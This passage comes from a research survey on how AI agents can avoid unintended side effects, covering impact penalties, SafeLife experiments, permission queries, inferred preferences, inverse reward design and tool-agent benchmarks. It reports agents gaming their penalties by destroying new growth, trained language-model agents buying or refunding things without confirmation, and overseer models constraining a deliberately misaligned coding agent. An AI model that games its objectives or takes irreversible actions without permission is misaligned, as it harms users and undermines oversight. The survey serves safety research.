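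The comparison provides little evidence about reachability itself, because the relative reachability agent counted only losses and used a baseline in which it had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences. More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to protect the crate in the crate world. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

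Krakovna and colleagues later tested the future-task approach in similar gridworlds. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with events around it, but with a baseline it avoided both interference and side effects.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns, which are often fragile, don't affect its score. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

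They trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. This is a penalty on variables, not options. On levels with spawners where the agent had to remove red cells, the averages over 100 levels, each played ten times, were as follows:

| Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
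|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Yellow patterns vary so much by themselves that they score about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone. A penalty of 0.5 protected the green patterns slightly and increased the damage to the yellow ones about tenfold.

The agent damaged the yellow patterns because its penalty used a starting-state baseline, which also led an agent to take the sushi off its belt. Each new yellow cell raised the penalty and restoring a cell's original value lowered it, so the agent had an incentive to destroy new growth. The penalty already covered yellow cells as well as green ones, so the damage wasn't a hidden effect and tracking more variables wouldn't have prevented it.

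Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, too many to give each one its own random reward, so the researchers derived an auxiliary goal from images of the game. They collected the images while the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, then shrank them, converted them to brightness values and trained a neural network to compress each one into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number as high as possible, whatever it represented. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from different situations, then 3.9 million more learning its real task with the penalty.

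| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% |

Agents with a SafeLife-style penalty on changed cells did less damage than agents using this method in the second and third tasks. Only the agent changes anything in those levels, so comparing cells with their starting state works well. In levels with spawners, agents with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

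A single auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal is enough to detect the damage. If they are right, this result is the best experimental support for using options to cover variables that nobody listed. However, the agents were tested on the same levels they were trained on, and side effects tended to increase when training used more levels.

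None of these gridworld or SafeLife experiments withheld a variable from the penalty and then measured what the agent did to it. In the gridworlds, the penalties distinguished all the states. In SafeLife, the task reward ignored the green cells, but the auxiliary goal came from images that included them. A direct test would erase the green cells from those images, train the agent as before and then count the damage to the cells. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that effects far from the agent might not show up in its auxiliary values, and that they hadn't tested the method where the agent can see only part of what matters.

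### Scores from overseers

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but no longer requires it to measure the agent's options. It replaces each attainable value with a score from an overseer, which may be a smaller language model or a simple safety check. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. In tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent, and in a set of games the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward.

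The method also adjusts μ after each step by adding η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss from that step, α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, one bad outcome with a loss of 1 raises μ by 0.095, and each safe step lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one step in twenty goes wrong. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of losses will not exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

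The guarantee covers only outcomes that count as losses. If the agent pollutes the wells and nobody records a loss, the method treats that step as safe and lowers μ. The pollution also adds nothing to the penalty unless it causes at least one overseer to score the action differently from the default.

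## Learning which variables matter, and acting when some are unknown

Overman and Bayati's method corrects an agent only after somebody records a loss, which is too late for the people who drink from the wells. An agent could instead find out what it is allowed to change before it acts, and be cautious where it can't. Whether it can do this depends on what it doesn't know.

### Unlabelled and missing variables

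Suppose the workshop agent's model includes the river, and the agent can predict that tipping solvent into the river would pollute it, but nobody has told the agent whether that is allowed. The river is then an unlabelled variable. The agent can ask about it, or leave it alone to be safe. But suppose the model contains nothing about groundwater. When the agent pours solvent into the pit in the woods, it predicts no change beyond the pit. Groundwater is a missing variable, so the agent can't ask about it or deliberately avoid contaminating it.

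An impact penalty treats the river and the groundwater alike if the state description omits both, but they need different remedies. The agent needs an answer from a person about the river, whereas with the groundwater it first needs evidence that its model is incomplete.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, unaware that this is a side effect. The paper proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback, or that someone change the surroundings, which here might mean rolling up the rug. This works even if the agent never learns about rugs, but a person has to foresee the problem.

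### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), an office robot has to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. It sorts the variables in its world, such as the position of a box, into free, locked and unknown features. It may change free features, such as its own location, and must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise.

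The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require the robot to open a door, and some also require it to move a box that may contain something fragile. Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. It plans as if all the unknown features were free, and its best plan crosses the carpet. Then it plans as if the carpet were locked, and its best plan moves a box and opens a door. It repeats this process until its best plans change no new features. No best plan changes the building's other box or other door, so the robot never asks about them.

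If the robot can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could miss by not asking a different question. Suppose the safe route scores 0, the route across the carpet scores 10 and the route through the door scores 6. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off-limits and the door is allowed, so it misses 6 points. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off-limits and the carpet is allowed, so it misses 10. It therefore asks about the carpet. In simulations with ten carpets and 1,500 random layouts, this method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation.

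The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has one safe plan and wants a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In one example, two routes both require changing feature 1, and each also requires changing one other feature, different for each route. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.6. Starting with a feature most likely to be free takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, two quick rules for choosing questions came close to the optimal number of questions. Computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time with 14 carpets.

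Both methods deal only with unlabelled variables. The robot has a complete model of how its actions change the features, and the 2020 paper assumes someone has supplied these features and that the person answering understands them. A robot with no variable for the carpet would walk across it.

An answer can also permit more than the person intended. Someone who allows the robot to dirty the carpet may be thinking of mud, not solvent. The 2018 paper considers more specific permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes the door before finishing, but these increase the number of questions the robot might need to ask.

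If the robot proves that it has no safe plan, it stops and reports this. This leaves the task unfinished, which is acceptable when the task is turning off a switch. But Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

### Allowing only approved changes

Treating unknown features as locked amounts to a whitelist, which forbids every change that nobody has approved. The workshop agent would then have no reason to switch from the river to the pit, because nobody has approved contaminating the soil either. The designers don't have to think of the soil, as long as the agent's model includes it. The same default covers new abilities if the agent can predict what they change.

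The drawback of the whitelist is that harmless changes also need approval. Suppose that taking the solvent to the depot changes 12 unlabelled features, such as the fuel in the van and the space left in the depot's tanks. If a person would approve each change independently with probability 0.95, the chance that they approve all 12 is only 54%. If the features were as fine-grained as the positions of air molecules, the whitelist would forbid every action.

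A whitelist can also make an agent interfere with other people. Zhang and colleagues' robot must avoid every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. They assume that only the robot changes these features, so the rule causes no trouble in their simulations. In a busy office, it would give the robot a reason to keep people off the carpet, since they might dirty it.

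Arbital suggests combining a whitelist with an impact penalty. The operators would approve a few expected consequences, such as cured patients noticing that they feel healthier, and the AI would minimise its remaining effects. This requires far fewer approvals than a pure whitelist, but the AI can again affect untracked variables without penalty.

### Showing the operators the largest effects

Arbital also proposes a more modest use for an impact measure, choosing what the operators should look at. The AI would list a plan's effects in order of size, and the operators would decide which ones to accept.

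An impact measure can be less accurate when it is used to sort effects for an operator to review than when it is used as a penalty. At the chemical plant, a penalty on the mass of waste favoured the toxic reaction. A list sorted by mass would still show the toxic waste to an operator, who could reject the plan. The measure only has to rank every important effect high enough for an operator to read it. If it rates all effects as equally large, the order is useless, and operators who can check 20 effects may miss the important one among 10,000.

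The list won't include any effect that the measure doesn't register. The proposal works only if the operators know about every large effect, so it doesn't solve the problem of untracked variables. Arbital also warns that the AI might prefer plans whose harmful consequences the operators are likely to approve by mistake. Designers would have to make sure that the AI gains nothing from approval itself.

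### Reading preferences from the state people leave behind

Asking people which variables matter takes up their time, and some of the answers may already be visible in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same assumption as impact penalties, that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a room still contains an intact vase after someone has lived there for a while, that person probably took care not to break it.

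Their algorithm simulates how people with many different sets of preferences would have behaved. It looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely, then adds them to the stated task. As a simplified example, suppose a vase stands on someone's shortest route to the door. It would survive a trip with probability 0.95 if they cared about it and 0.2 if they didn't. If a robot initially considers both equally likely, seeing the vase intact after one trip raises the probability that they care from 50% to 83%. After five independent trips, it is above 99.9%. If the vase stands in a corner the person never visits, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether they care.

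Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with an agent that followed only the stated task and with two kinds of impact penalty, in small grid environments:

| Environment | Stated task only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the person's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
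| Apples to collect, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase away from the person's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

When penalized for changed features, the agent broke the toy train to stop it from changing position. In the battery environment, both penalties discouraged the agent from using up a battery, even though the person wanted the train to keep running. The inferred preferences distinguished wanted changes from unwanted ones.

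In the last row, the algorithm used the person's known starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When Shah and colleagues had it account for every possible starting point, some routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

That fix doesn't help with things people have never been able to affect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable systems. Such systems could change many things that people have never had the power to damage, and the state of the world contains little evidence of what people want for those things.

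The algorithm also handles only unlabelled variables. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases, and gave the algorithm a complete model of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the handwritten features with ones that a neural network learned from data about the environment, and used a second network to simulate the person's actions backwards in time. This method could reproduce skills such as balancing in simulated robots, in some cases from a single observed state. The experiments did not concern side effects.

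They had to learn the features separately because one state contains too little information to determine which features matter. A system that tried to learn everything from a single state might infer that people want exactly that state. Learned features can cover things that no designer listed, but only if those things appear in the data and the network preserves them when it compresses the data.

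### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The objective that designers write down is also evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, and neither the reward nor her test maps include any.

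A literal robot that later encounters lava may drive straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot treats the reward as Alice's attempt to get good behaviour on her test maps. It considers possible true rewards w* and assumes that she was more likely to choose a stated reward w̃ if it led to behaviour that w* rates highly on those maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β × expected true reward on the test maps )

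Here β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Since the maps contained no lava, a reward that heavily penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The stated reward is therefore no evidence about whether Alice wants the robot to avoid lava.

The robot must then act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves time worth 4 points, and the true value of crossing lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is worth 4 points on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes it. The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, under which the shortcut scores −6, so it goes around.

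Inverse Reward Design describes tests of a robot on maps that were about 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for lava, it reliably avoided it. In another test, the indicator was removed and each square instead produced 50 numbers, which formed an unfamiliar pattern for lava. The designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, but none of lava. The robot still avoided most of the lava, because the rewards consistent with its training disagreed about the unfamiliar numbers.

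It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, so the robot received a familiar label instead of an unfamiliar pattern.

This method comes closer than the earlier ones to handling missing variables. The robot can avoid lava without a variable called "lava" if lava makes its observations unusual. But if polluted groundwater never affects the workshop agent's sensors, every observation looks normal and the agent has no reason to be cautious.

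The method can also fail when the designer misses a side effect during testing. If solvent contaminates the wells and nobody notices, the agent will still assume that Alice saw good behaviour and chose her reward accordingly. It will then treat her failure to penalise the contamination as evidence that she doesn't mind it.

Caution about unfamiliar things can also make a robot avoid good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later added risk-averse planning. The 2018 method still assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, so the designer's answers could change the weights but could not add a missing feature.

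### Noticing that no feature fits

Andreea Bobu and colleagues worked on robot arms that people correct by pushing, sometimes because of something the robot may not represent. Suppose an arm carrying a cup of coffee has features only for its speed and its height above the table, and a person pushes it sideways, away from a laptop. If the robot has to explain the push using only those two features, it may wrongly infer that the person wants it to move lower.

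In their approach, the robot also estimates how well its best explanation fits the push. If no combination of speed and height explains the push well, the robot treats the push as weak evidence about both and barely changes its objective. In later work, people could teach the robot the missing feature by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong, such as just above the laptop, to places where it is weak.

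This does address missing variables, but like learning from patches, it requires a person to notice the problem first. Someone standing beside the arm can see that the laptop is in danger, but nobody will push the workshop agent away from the pit if nobody knows that the pit drains into the wells. The robot loses little usefulness because it keeps working, but it may go on carrying coffee over laptops until somebody teaches it the feature.

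### Removing the incentive to use sensitive variables

Sometimes designers know that a variable is sensitive but can't say what value it should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a content recommender, which may earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Few designers would want to write down which tastes users should have. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action.

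Their method removes the agent's incentive to use delicate variables as a means to its goal. It scores each action a as if the delicate variables Z would develop as they would under some default action ā:

score of a = E[ U(a, Z under ā) ]

The agent gets no credit for anything it gains by changing Z. In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues' agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way, earning 1 point instead of 10.

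Unlike an impact penalty, this method gives the agent no reason to keep a delicate variable from changing. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The agent also has no incentive to offset through that variable. But it has no reason to avoid accidentally harming a delicate variable either, so the method is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it.

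That condition is a serious problem for hidden effects. Suppose the designers of the workshop agent mark the river as delicate. Dumping solvent there saves time worth 20 points because the agent can empty the container nearby. It would save just as much time if the river somehow stayed clean, so it keeps all 20 points and still dumps the solvent. The method discourages an agent from manipulating people, because the gain then comes from the change in the people, but it doesn't discourage pollution that is merely a by-product.

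Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted because users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

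Designers using this method don't need to list every variable or decide which values are good, but they do have to identify the delicate variables and draw a causal graph of how those variables affect everything else. Farquhar and colleagues call identifying the delicate variables a complicated ethical decision, and say drawing the graph is difficult in real settings because it is unclear how to divide up reality. The graph will also leave out any variable the designers overlook.

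### Side-effect tests for agents that use tools

Language-model agents act through software tools, and a tool's designer can declare in advance what the tool changes. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool has such a declaration. The declaration specifies whether the tool only computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes a change that can't be undone, such as deleting a file or spending money. It also lists the records the tool reads and writes.

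To score an agent, the system replays its actions on a fresh copy of the data. The agent fails if it misses the goal or changes any record unrelated to the task. It also fails if it takes an irreversible action without the user's confirmation, repeats an action such as sending an email, or changes a record without reading it first.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models on office tasks and tested them both there and on a simulated online shop whose tools they had never encountered. Before training, their main model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After basic training on examples, it took none and completed over 99% of the tasks. In the shop, the results were mixed:

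| Training | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Office and public examples | 79% | 37 |
| Same, with misleading refusals removed | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with declared effects shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Same, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |
| Same, followed by training on pairs of good and bad actions | 67% | 5 |

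Most of the trained models were more likely than the untrained one to buy, cancel or refund things without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the model associating asking with the names of the office tools. Showing the model the declared effects reduced these cases from 24 to 19, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most careful version completed fewer tasks than the untrained model.

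A designer who tested these models only on office tasks would have concluded that they had learned to ask first. The failure in the shop is unlikely to come from a missing variable, since the untrained model usually asked before spending money. Language models have read about carpets, wells and bank accounts, so they represent far more than the handwritten features in the earlier experiments did. But they often lack a reliable habit of checking what a particular user permits.

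Other tests use similar scoring. By Kovalenko and Redchych's account, AppWorld runs agents on nine simulated applications and checks the final database for unintended changes. In ClawsBench, a 2026 test with mock email, calendar and document services, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs, even with full supporting software around the model. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools, so testers can look for risky actions without real consequences. Such a simulator could describe harms that no database records, but only those the model predicts.

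Declarations are also beginning to appear outside tests. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. These marks are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the marks common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

Tests based on stored records can detect an extra deleted file or a duplicate order, but not what happens to people as a result. EffectWorld partly compensates by classing every sent email as irreversible, on the grounds that the recipients have read it. This accounts for an effect outside the database without tracking it, but it gives a lunch invitation and a letter of resignation the same label. The simulated user confirms the agent's proposals, so the test measures whether the agent asks, not whether a real person would have understood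 what they were agreeing to.
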